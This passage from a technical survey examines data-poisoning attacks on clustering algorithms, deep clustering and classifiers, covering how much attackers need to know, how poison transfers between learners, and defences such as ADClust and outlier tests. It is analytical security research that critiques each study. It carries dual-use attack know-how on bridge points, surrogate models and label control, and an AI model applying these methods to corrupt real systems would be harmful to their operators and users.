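The genetic search did about as well as the one-point attack in most cases and much better on the digits 2 and 3. It also altered fewer features, and in the hand posture test it typically needed to change only one of the nine coordinates. But Cinà and colleagues varied the mutation rate by dataset and change limit, which may have helped their method. Their attack also didn't have to keep the altered sample from being an outlier.

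### What the main experiments measured

In their larger tests, Cinà and colleagues attacked k-means, Ward's method and spectral clustering by altering many samples at once. They measured the effect with adjusted mutual information, which, like the adjusted Rand index, is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Spectral clustering treats the points as a network in which similar points have strong links. It uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links to give every point new coordinates, then usually runs k-means on them. K-means uses averages, but the coordinates depend on how strongly the groups are linked, so a point added in the gap between two groups can change the clusters. If similarity is $e^{-d^2/4}$ for points a distance $d$ apart, the strongest link between the groups {0, 1} and {5, 6} is 0.018. A point added at 3 has a link of 0.37 to the nearest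 point in each group, about 20 times as strong.

On 800 pictures of ankle boots and 800 of shirts, the scores of all three algorithms fell steadily as the attacker altered more boots by larger amounts. K-means held up better than spectral clustering. The difference was wider on photographs of aeroplanes, frogs and cars, which the researchers first converted into features with a trained neural network. In that test, they altered the features directly and then reconstructed matching images by feature collision, so they didn't show that an attacker limited to small pixel changes could do as much. On boots and shirts, the results were substantially the same whether the adjusted Rand index or the clustering distance guided the attack.

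The falling scores are hard to interpret because they include the altered samples. The attacker moved between 1% and 60% of the boots towards the shirts. If 10% of the boots changed cluster and nothing else did, the score would drop to about 0.76. If 60% did, it would drop to about 0.24. Much of the measured damage could therefore come from altered boots that really were closer to the shirts. The clustering distance of Biggio and colleagues avoids this problem by leaving out the attacker's points. The one-point experiments avoid it too, since at most one of the samples that changed cluster had been altered.

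### Sonic and transfer between algorithms

Running the victim's algorithm 110 times is slow on large datasets. Sonic, the attack by Villani and colleagues, speeds up the search by scoring candidates with FISHDBC, an approximation of HDBSCAN. Sonic clusters the unaltered samples once and saves the result. To test a candidate, it copies the saved result, inserts the altered samples and updates the clusters around them.

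The running time therefore depends mainly on how many samples the attacker alters. On 4,000 MNIST images, Sonic was about 27 times as fast as the older method when the attacker altered 1% of the images, and 8 to 10 times as fast at 10%. On a larger set of CIFAR-10 images, it was 84 times as fast at 1% and 22 times as fast at 10%. It was little or no faster on datasets with fewer than about 500 samples or 200 features. The two methods did similar damage to HDBSCAN.

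Sonic's attacker needs more knowledge than in the two earlier attacks, because they choose a surrogate that resembles the victim's algorithm and so must know how that algorithm works. Villani and colleagues also tested mismatched surrogates by preparing poison for HDBSCAN and using it on other algorithms. In the table, the first number in each cell is the adjusted mutual information after that attack, where lower scores mean more damage. The number in brackets, calculated from the differences they report, is the score when the attacker used the older method directly on the algorithm in that row. The attacker could change each feature by up to 0.2 in the first and third columns of results and by up to 0.5 in the others.

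| Algorithm under attack | MNIST, 1% altered | MNIST, 10% altered | Newsgroups, 5% altered | Newsgroups, 10% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN | 0.15 (0.18) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.68 (0.69) | 0.49 (0.49) |
| DBSCAN | 0.07 (0.07) | 0.07 (0.06) | 0.20 (0.21) | 0.20 (0.22) |
| Single linkage | 0.04 (0.04) | 0.04 (0.04) | 0.20 (0.21) | 0.20 (0.22) |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 (0.98) | 0.69 (0.63) | 0.86 (0.73) | 0.65 (0.75) |
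| Average linkage | 0.99 (0.96) | 0.69 (0.66) | 0.77 (0.78) | 0.63 (0.57) |
| Ward | 1.00 (0.98) | 0.69 (0.65) | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.93 (0.58) |

The MNIST data contained the digits 0 and 4, and the newsgroup data contained about 2,300 messages on four topics. Average linkage measures how close two clusters are by averaging the distances between the members of one and the members of the other.

On MNIST, these results support the 2013 suggestion. Altering 1% of the images ruined the results of the three algorithms that depend on gaps or density, but hardly affected Ward's method or average linkage, even when the attacker targeted them directly. If every altered image had changed cluster and no others had, the score would still have been about 0.93, so most of the damage to HDBSCAN involved images that the attacker hadn't touched. With 10% altered, the score under Ward's method fell to 0.69, which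 is still above the 0.61 expected on the same assumption. Complete linkage did just as well, so averaging isn't the only way to resist this kind of attack.

The newsgroup results are less favourable. Poison prepared for HDBSCAN barely affected Ward's method, but an attack aimed directly at Ward's method lowered its score to 0.58 with 10% of the messages altered. If all the altered messages had come from one of four equal topics and moved to another, the score would have stayed near 0.85, so many untouched messages probably moved as well. Ward's method scored highly under the transferred attack mainly because the poison didn't suit it. Villani and colleagues didn't test k-means, so their results apply to it only indirectly, through other algorithms that use averages.

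The very low scores for DBSCAN and single linkage barely changed with the amount of poison, so they also call for some caution. The researchers tuned each algorithm to give the best clean grouping, which may have left the cutoff so close to the point where clusters merge that almost any disturbance would merge them. A comparison with random changes of the same size would help settle this.

### Deep clustering

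Deep clustering trains a neural network to produce features that are easy to group. One common design, similar to deep k-means, learns a function $h$ that turns each input into features, a function $g$ that reconstructs the input from them, and a set of centres:

$$\min_{h,\,g,\,c}\;\sum_i \lVert x_i-g(h(x_i))\rVert^2+\beta\sum_i\min_j\lVert h(x_i)-c_j\rVert^2$$

The first term keeps the features informative. Without it, the network could make the second term zero by giving every input the same features. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of clustering relative to reconstruction. A poisoned input can affect the centres and also the features of every other input, because all inputs pass through the same network.

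Deep clustering trains a network that can assign new inputs to clusters. An attacker can therefore poison the training data or alter an input to the trained network. The second attack is not possible against most clustering algorithms.

Zhang and Tang published a poisoning attack on deep clustering in 2024. According to Villani and colleagues, it exploits features that reliably characterise a category, and it targets deep k-means and VaDE, a related method that models each cluster's features as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The same study creates misleading inputs for ordinary k-means by moving clean samples to the border between clusters.

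A better-known study, *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models* by Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022), is about evasion. The attacker trains a generator network to make small changes to images, using only the outputs of a trained clustering model. The changes greatly reduced the performance of several leading models and of Face++, a commercial service that groups photographs of faces. The attack doesn't change the clustering model's weights, so these results don't show how much damage poisoned training data would do.

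Defences for deep clustering have mostly dealt with this second kind of attack or with accidental errors. In 2021, Park and colleagues introduced RUC, which treats an existing model's cluster assignments as labels that may be wrong, separates the more reliable ones from the rest and retrains the model. They reported better resistance to small adversarial changes in the input. Retraining on reliable assignments might also reduce the effect of some poisoned data, but an attacker could try to make poisoned images that the model assigns to clusters with high confidence. The 2022 study tested several unsupervised defences against its own attack, and none stopped it.

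### Outlier removal and repeated runs

Outlier removal should work well against the point at 100, but it offers little protection against an attacker who moves a sample into the middle of another cluster. In the proof by Chhabra and colleagues, for example, the altered sample sits exactly at a cluster's centre, so trimmed k-means would discard almost any other point first.

In their experiments, Chhabra and colleagues chose the limits on each feature so that the altered sample would pass an outlier test of their own. The test starts from a standard measure called Mahalanobis depth,

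$$\frac{1}{1+(x-\bar{x})^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\bar{x})}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the data and $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary together. The depth is 1 at the average and falls towards 0 farther away. For data with many features, they calculated an adapted version of this score for each feature separately and gave each sample its lowest score. They required the altered sample to score higher than at least a tenth of the data.

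This is a weak test. In one MNIST experiment, the altered image scored only 0.067, yet almost half of the images scored lower. With 784 pixels, an ordinary image probably needs only one stroke in an unusual place to get a low score. Testing each feature separately also misses strange combinations of ordinary values. Cinà and colleagues found that some altered images contained pixel values above the maximum of 255, which a simple range check would have caught. But that check alone would not have stopped the attack, because forcing the pixels back into range reduced the damage only slightly, from 24 images to 21 and from 11 to 9 in the two cases where it made any difference.

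Running a clustering algorithm many times and keeping the best result can protect against a bad choice of starting centres. Cinà and colleagues tested this approach under a poisoning attack, using 1,400 newsgroup messages about baseball and guns. They ran k-means 20 times and kept the result with the highest silhouette score, then did the same with three versions of spectral clustering. The attack still considerably lowered the quality of the clusters from both methods.

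All the runs use the same poisoned data, so repeating them can't remove the poison. The silhouette score can even be higher for the attacker's result. In the example with 0, 1, 5, 6 and 100, the grouping that isolates the poison scores 0.77, compared with 0.04 for the one that keeps the original groups.

Outlier removal and repeated runs were both tested against attackers who had adapted to them, but the classifier that Crussell and Kegelmeyer tested for DBSCAN was not. Chhabra and colleagues set the limits on their attack to satisfy the outlier test, and Cinà and colleagues scored each candidate attack on the output of the repeated runs.

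### Grid clustering with a few labels

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues proposed treating clustering as a game between the algorithm and the attacker. Wei, Xi and Kantarcioglu developed a defence partly along these lines, called ADClust, in *Adversarial Clustering* (2018). It assumes that an analyst has labelled a few samples as normal or malicious, but too few to train a good classifier. ADClust looks for regions that are safe to trust and leaves doubtful samples for inspection.

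ADClust divides the range of each feature into sections to form a grid of cells. It counts each point's neighbours within a set distance, comparing the point only with those in nearby cells to save time. A simple classifier trained on the labelled samples then gives every other point a score from 0 (malicious) to 1 (normal). ADClust converts this score to a scale from $-k$ to $k$, where $k$ is now a weight chosen by the analyst, and multiplies the result by the number of neighbours. A score of 0.5 becomes zero, so a point that the classifier can't assign to either class never counts as clearly normal or malicious, however many neighbours it has.

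ADClust joins nearby points with strong scores into normal and malicious regions. It then clusters all the points again without the labels and compares the two results. If one of the larger clusters contains both normal and malicious regions, the points between them form a mixed area that needs inspection. Ideally, a bridge between two groups would fall in such an area instead of merging them unnoticed.

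Finally, the algorithm draws a "defensive wall" inside each normal region. One version of the wall is an ellipse around the region's centre $\hat\mu$:

$$(x-\hat\mu)^\top S^{-1}(x-\hat\mu)=\chi^2_p(\alpha)$$

Here $S$ describes the spread of the region, $p$ is the number of features, and $\chi^2_p(\alpha)$ sets the size of the ellipse so that it would contain a share $\alpha$ of normally distributed points. With two features and $\alpha=0.6$, the boundary is about 1.35 standard deviations from the centre and would leave 40% of the legitimate samples outside for inspection.

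To choose $\alpha$, Wei and colleagues simulated a game in which attackers move their samples towards the centre of the normal data and are penalised more the farther they move them. The defender loses points for every legitimate sample outside the wall and many more for every malicious one inside. When the defender moved first, it usually chose a small wall and the attackers made large moves. When the defender could respond to the attackers, the best values of $\alpha$ for elliptical walls were between 0.85 and 0.95. Wei and colleagues say that ADClust follows the second case, but they recommend values from 0.6 to 0.8, presumably as a more cautious compromise.

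ADClust was tested on three simulated datasets and on KDD Cup 1999, a set of network connections, about 40% of which are intrusions. The simulated data contained overlapping normal and malicious groups, with labels for 2% of the points in the known groups. On one dataset, where a normal group lay between two malicious groups or the reverse, two semi-supervised methods misclassified an entire group, while ADClust marked the overlaps for inspection.

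On the network data, Wei and colleagues used 25,192 connections and labelled only 100 of them in each run of their main test. The median share of normal connections inside the walls was between 85% and 87%, depending on the settings, clearly above the 60% or so in the data as a whole. Still, around one in seven connections in the supposedly safe region was an intrusion. The researchers compared their approach to an airport fast lane for trusted passengers, but these results fall well short of the fast lane's aim of letting no attacker through.

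The intruders in the 1999 data weren't trying to defeat ADClust, and the simulated datasets represented attacks that had already happened. Attackers adapted only in the separate game, where the defender already knew the centre and spread of the normal data. The full algorithm estimates both from the points in each normal region. An attacker who got samples into that region could shift the centre or widen the wall, which would make room for more attack samples.

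## What the attacker must know, and whether poison carries over between learners

Many of the strongest attacks assume the attacker knows the whole system. A real attacker may not know the training data, the features the system extracts from each example, the learning algorithm, or the algorithm's settings and random seed (the number that fixes choices such as a network's starting weights). The attacker can prepare the poison using a substitute for whatever is missing.

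| Unknown | Substitute | When the substitute fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Similar data from the same kind of source | The weak spot exists only in the victim's own sample |
| Features | Published descriptions of similar systems | The system ignores the features that the attacker changed |
| Algorithm | Another learner that the attacker can train | The two learners respond differently to the poison |
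| Settings and random seed | Typical settings, and several training runs from different starts | The victim penalises large weights much more or much less than the substitute does |

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the attacker knows the features. This is reasonable for images, where the features are usually the pixels, but it's a bigger assumption for malware. In Drebin, a collection of Android apps, each app has about a million yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission. For their tests of evasion, Demontis and colleagues kept only the 5,000 that best separated malware from harmless apps. Changing a discarded feature would achieve nothing for a poisoner unless the poison also altered which features the system kept.

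### What seeing the training data is worth

Deng and colleagues compared two attackers on the same LASSO problem to measure how much it helps to know the training data. The features are random draws from a bell-shaped distribution, and the response depends on a few of them plus noise. Both attackers know the algorithm and the distribution, including which features matter, and both may add $k$ rows of limited size. The data-aware attacker sees the training data before choosing the rows, while the data-oblivious attacker must choose them without seeing it. An attack succeeds if the added rows change which features LASSO selects.

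They proved that for any $k$ and any two probabilities, say 1% and 99%, there is a version of this problem in which the oblivious attacker's chance of winning is at most the lower probability and the aware attacker's is at least the higher one. The theorem compares their chances when both use the same number of rows. It doesn't give separate row counts for the two attackers, but the proof shows what would cause them to differ.

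For each unselected feature $i$, consider the sum

$$\alpha_i = \sum_j x_{ji}\,\big(y_j - f(x_j)\big)$$

over the training examples. This is $\lambda$ times the number $r$ from the earlier attack on LASSO, so LASSO leaves the feature out as long as $\alpha_i$ stays between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. (This $\lambda$ is $n$ times the one in the earlier LASSO formula.) An attacker can add a row with a 1 for feature $i$, zeros everywhere else and a label of 1. The model predicts zero for that row, so the row raises $\alpha_i$ by exactly 1 and leaves every other feature's sum alone. A label of −1 lowers it by 1. Getting the feature selected therefore takes about $\lambda - |\alpha_i|$ rows.

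Suppose there are 100,000 irrelevant features whose sums vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10, and $\lambda$ is 55. The largest sum will typically be around 45 in absolute value, so an aware attacker, who can see the data, needs about ten rows. An oblivious attacker, who picks a feature blindly, needs 55 rows on average because they can't tell whether its sum is positive or negative. With a budget of 15 rows, the aware attacker succeeds more than 99% of the time and the oblivious one about once in 30,000 attempts. Adding more irrelevant features makes it more likely that one of them is close to selection, but this helps only the aware attacker, because the oblivious one still can't tell which feature it is.

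The limit on each row matters as much as the attacker's ignorance. The proof requires the absolute values in a row to add up to at most 1, but the paper in places states a looser limit on each value separately. Under the looser limit, an oblivious attacker could set all 100,000 irrelevant features to 1 or −1 at random and repeat that row 15 times. This would move every sum by 15 and, in the example, get at least one irrelevant feature selected about 96% of the time.

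### The experiments on partial knowledge

Deng and colleagues tested attackers who saw anything from none to all of the training data, in steps of 5%. Each attacker looked in the visible data for the feature closest to being selected, then added rows like those above until LASSO selected it. On 300 artificial examples with 500,000 features, the attacker who saw no data needed far more rows on average than the one who saw all of it.

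The results were similar on two medical datasets whose features are genes. TOX has 5,748 genes from 171 patients, and SMK has 19,993 genes from 187 smokers with and without lung cancer. Even attackers who saw half the data couldn't identify the feature closest to selection. On MNIST, where each pixel is a feature, the number of rows fell faster as the attacker saw more data. The researchers attribute this to MNIST being less noisy.

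In these attacks, an attacker who knew less needed more poisoned rows but could still succeed. The penalty for the SMK dataset was 9.35, so by the paper's theorem, ten added rows with the right label are enough to get any gene selected. An attacker who guesses the wrong label needs at most about 19 rows, or 9% of the enlarged dataset.

Deng and colleagues also compared the two attackers on a classifier that separates points in a plane with a straight line through the origin. An attacker who sees the data can put all the poison next to the true line, with the wrong labels, and raise the error roughly in proportion to the poisoned share $\varepsilon$. An attacker who doesn't know the line's angle wastes most of the poison, because only points near the line have much effect, and the average error rises at most in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. But an attacker with surrogate data could estimate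 the angle from a small sample, so the $\varepsilon^2$ limit applies to an attacker who knows much less.

Seeing the data matters more when attackers delete examples than when they add them. Blind deletion only leaves a smaller random sample, while an attacker who sees the data can remove the examples that show exactly where the line should go.

### Why surrogate PDF files worked

In the PDF malware study by Xiao and colleagues, poison prepared on 300 surrogate files worked about as well as poison prepared on the real training set. That attacker was data-oblivious by the definition above, so the result seems to conflict with the theorem.

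The difference lies in how much the attacker can learn about the victim's sample from its source. In the LASSO problem that Deng and colleagues constructed, irrelevant features differ only by chance, so an oblivious attacker who knows the distribution perfectly still cannot tell which one is closest to selection. But PDF keywords really do differ in how often they appear in malware. If a keyword's correlation with the label is 0.3 in the whole collection, it will be between about 0.2 and 0.4 in most samples of 300 files. A surrogate sample therefore contains many of the patterns that the victim's model will rely on.

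The PDF attacker also had more freedom in designing each poisoned example, because the limit of 20 applied to each keyword separately. One file could change many features at once, so the attacker didn't need to find a single weak one. The goal was easier too, since the attack aimed to make the model worse in general.

Deng and colleagues suggest keeping training data secret as a defence, for example when several organisations use cryptography to train a joint model without showing each other their data. The two results indicate that secrecy would help most when a dataset has thousands of features and few examples, because much of the weakness there is accidental. It would help a malware detector much less if the attacker can download similar files from the same public collection.

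### Poisoning an unknown classifier

When poison prepared on one learner also damages another, researchers say that it transfers. Demontis and colleagues explained transfer by asking how much the victim's validation loss rises when the attacker moves a poisoned point a short distance $\delta$ in the direction that looks best on the surrogate. To a first approximation, the rise is

$$\Delta L \approx \delta \, \lVert \nabla L \rVert \cos\theta$$

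where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the point's position and $\theta$ is the angle between that gradient and the surrogate's. Suppose the victim's gradient has a length of 5 and the attacker moves the point by 0.1. With full knowledge, the loss rises by 0.5. If the surrogate's gradient is 60 degrees off, it rises by 0.25, and beyond 90 degrees the attack improves the victim's model.

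The length of the gradient depends only on the victim. Models with weak regularisation tend to have longer gradients because they fit individual training points more closely. The formula leaves out a third factor, which is how much the surrogate's loss changes when the attacker trains it on a different sample. If the loss changes a lot, the search may end at a point that harms only that surrogate.

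Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on images of the digits 8 and 9, with 500 clean training images and up to 125 poisoned ones. They prepared the poison using support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge classifiers, each with strong and weak regularisation. They then tried it on the same kinds of model, as well as on neural networks and random forests.

Poison generally transferred best when the surrogate's regularisation was similar to the victim's. Strongly regularised logistic and ridge surrogates were an exception, as they worked better against linear models in general. The angle between the gradients predicted how well an attack would transfer. Sometimes poison prepared on a surrogate did more damage than poison prepared on the victim itself, probably because the surrogate's smoother loss helped the search avoid poor solutions.

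For evasion, by contrast, strongly regularised surrogates worked best against nearly every target model, because their loss varies less from sample to sample. The poisoning objective was already fairly stable for most classifiers, so matching the victim's level of regularisation mattered more. An attacker who wants to poison an unknown model therefore benefits from learning how strongly it is regularised, and the researchers cite published techniques for estimating this.

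The advantage of a matching surrogate is less certain than these results suggest. In a second experiment, which used 300 training photographs of faces, strongly and weakly regularised surrogates did not differ significantly in how well their poison transferred, for any of the four types of model. The researchers suggest that the training sets were too small.

### Transfer to and from neural networks

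The neural networks resisted poison made with strongly regularised linear surrogates, and random forests were also quite robust. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these models can fit a few unusual points without changing how they classify the rest. Poison made for a strongly regularised model is especially unusual because small changes to an image barely affect such a model, so the attacker has to make large, visible ones.

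They didn't test poison prepared on a network, because they considered efficient indiscriminate attacks on networks an open problem. Muñoz-González and colleagues had tested transfer in both directions a year earlier, using the small network and two linear models from their spam and ransomware experiments. In these tests, the attacker knew the training data but not the algorithm.

| Poison prepared on | Tested on | Result |
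|---|---|---|
| Linear model | The other linear model | Nearly the same effect as on the surrogate |
| Linear model | Small network | Weaker, but still noticeable |
| Small network | Either linear model | Much weaker |

The angle between two gradients is the same whichever model serves as the surrogate, so it can't by itself explain why poison transferred better from linear models to the network than in the other direction. One possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that the network's loss has more local peaks, so the search often ends at poison that works only against that network.

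Both studies used small training sets, and larger sets weakened some of the older indiscriminate attacks. Gradient matching, a targeted attack, worked on networks trained from new random weights, which suggests that targeted attackers can cope with not knowing the random seed.

### From one kind of learner to another

Sonic's poison transferred between some clustering algorithms, but these all perform the same task. Neither Demontis and colleagues nor Muñoz-González and colleagues tested a network with poison made for clustering or feature selection. The closest tests used poison made for ridge classifiers, which fit the same kind of linear function, with the same penalty, as the ridge regression that Xiao and colleagues used to rank features. Poison for one should therefore resemble poison for the other, and poison made for strongly regularised ridge classifiers did fairly little harm to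 the networks. But those tests measured classification error, so they don't show whether poison that scrambles a feature list would also harm a network.

Clustering poison seems less likely to transfer. A classifier would receive a bridge point with a label, and one correctly labelled point between two classes should not cause it to merge them.

### From feature vectors to real files

A gradient search produces a list of feature values, and the attacker then has to create a real example that has them. This is easy when the features are pixels, because any grid of allowed values is a valid image. Rounding to 256 brightness levels changes each value by at most 0.2% of its range. When the features are internal to a network, the attacker can use feature collision to search for an image that produces them.

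Rounding distorts malware features more. It can shift a keyword count that ranges from 0 to 20 by up to 2.5% of its range, and a yes-or-no feature by up to half. If the search raises three yes-or-no features from 0 to 0.4, rounding returns all three to 0 and removes the attack.

Malware features also depend on one another. A PDF file embeds a resource, such as a script, by stating its type with keywords and then including its content, so an attacker may be unable to add one keyword alone. In their evasion tests on Android malware, Demontis and colleagues allowed the attacker only to add features, as in the attack on Malheur, so that the malware would still work. Poisoning can be less restrictive, because a poisoned file only has to enter the training set and receive the label the attacker wants, without having to infect anyone.

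The label can be the hardest part of a poisoning sample to control. Many gradient attacks start by flipping a label, which takes a single change in a table of numbers. But in Drebin, an app counts as malicious if at least five of ten anti-virus scanners flag it. To flip a label there, an attacker would need a harmless app that at least five scanners flag or a malicious one that at least six miss.

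Text is easier to produce if a spam filter records only which words occur, because the attacker can write an email that contains the chosen words. Labels may also be easier to control. Xiao and colleagues describe spam filters that retrain on emails labelled by their users, so an attacker with an account on the service can supply both the message and its label.

The PDF experiment poisoned the training data with vectors of keyword counts, and the paper doesn't describe building files from them. To cause the tenfold rise in LASSO's error in practice, an attacker would have to produce all 75 files and get each one labelled as planned.
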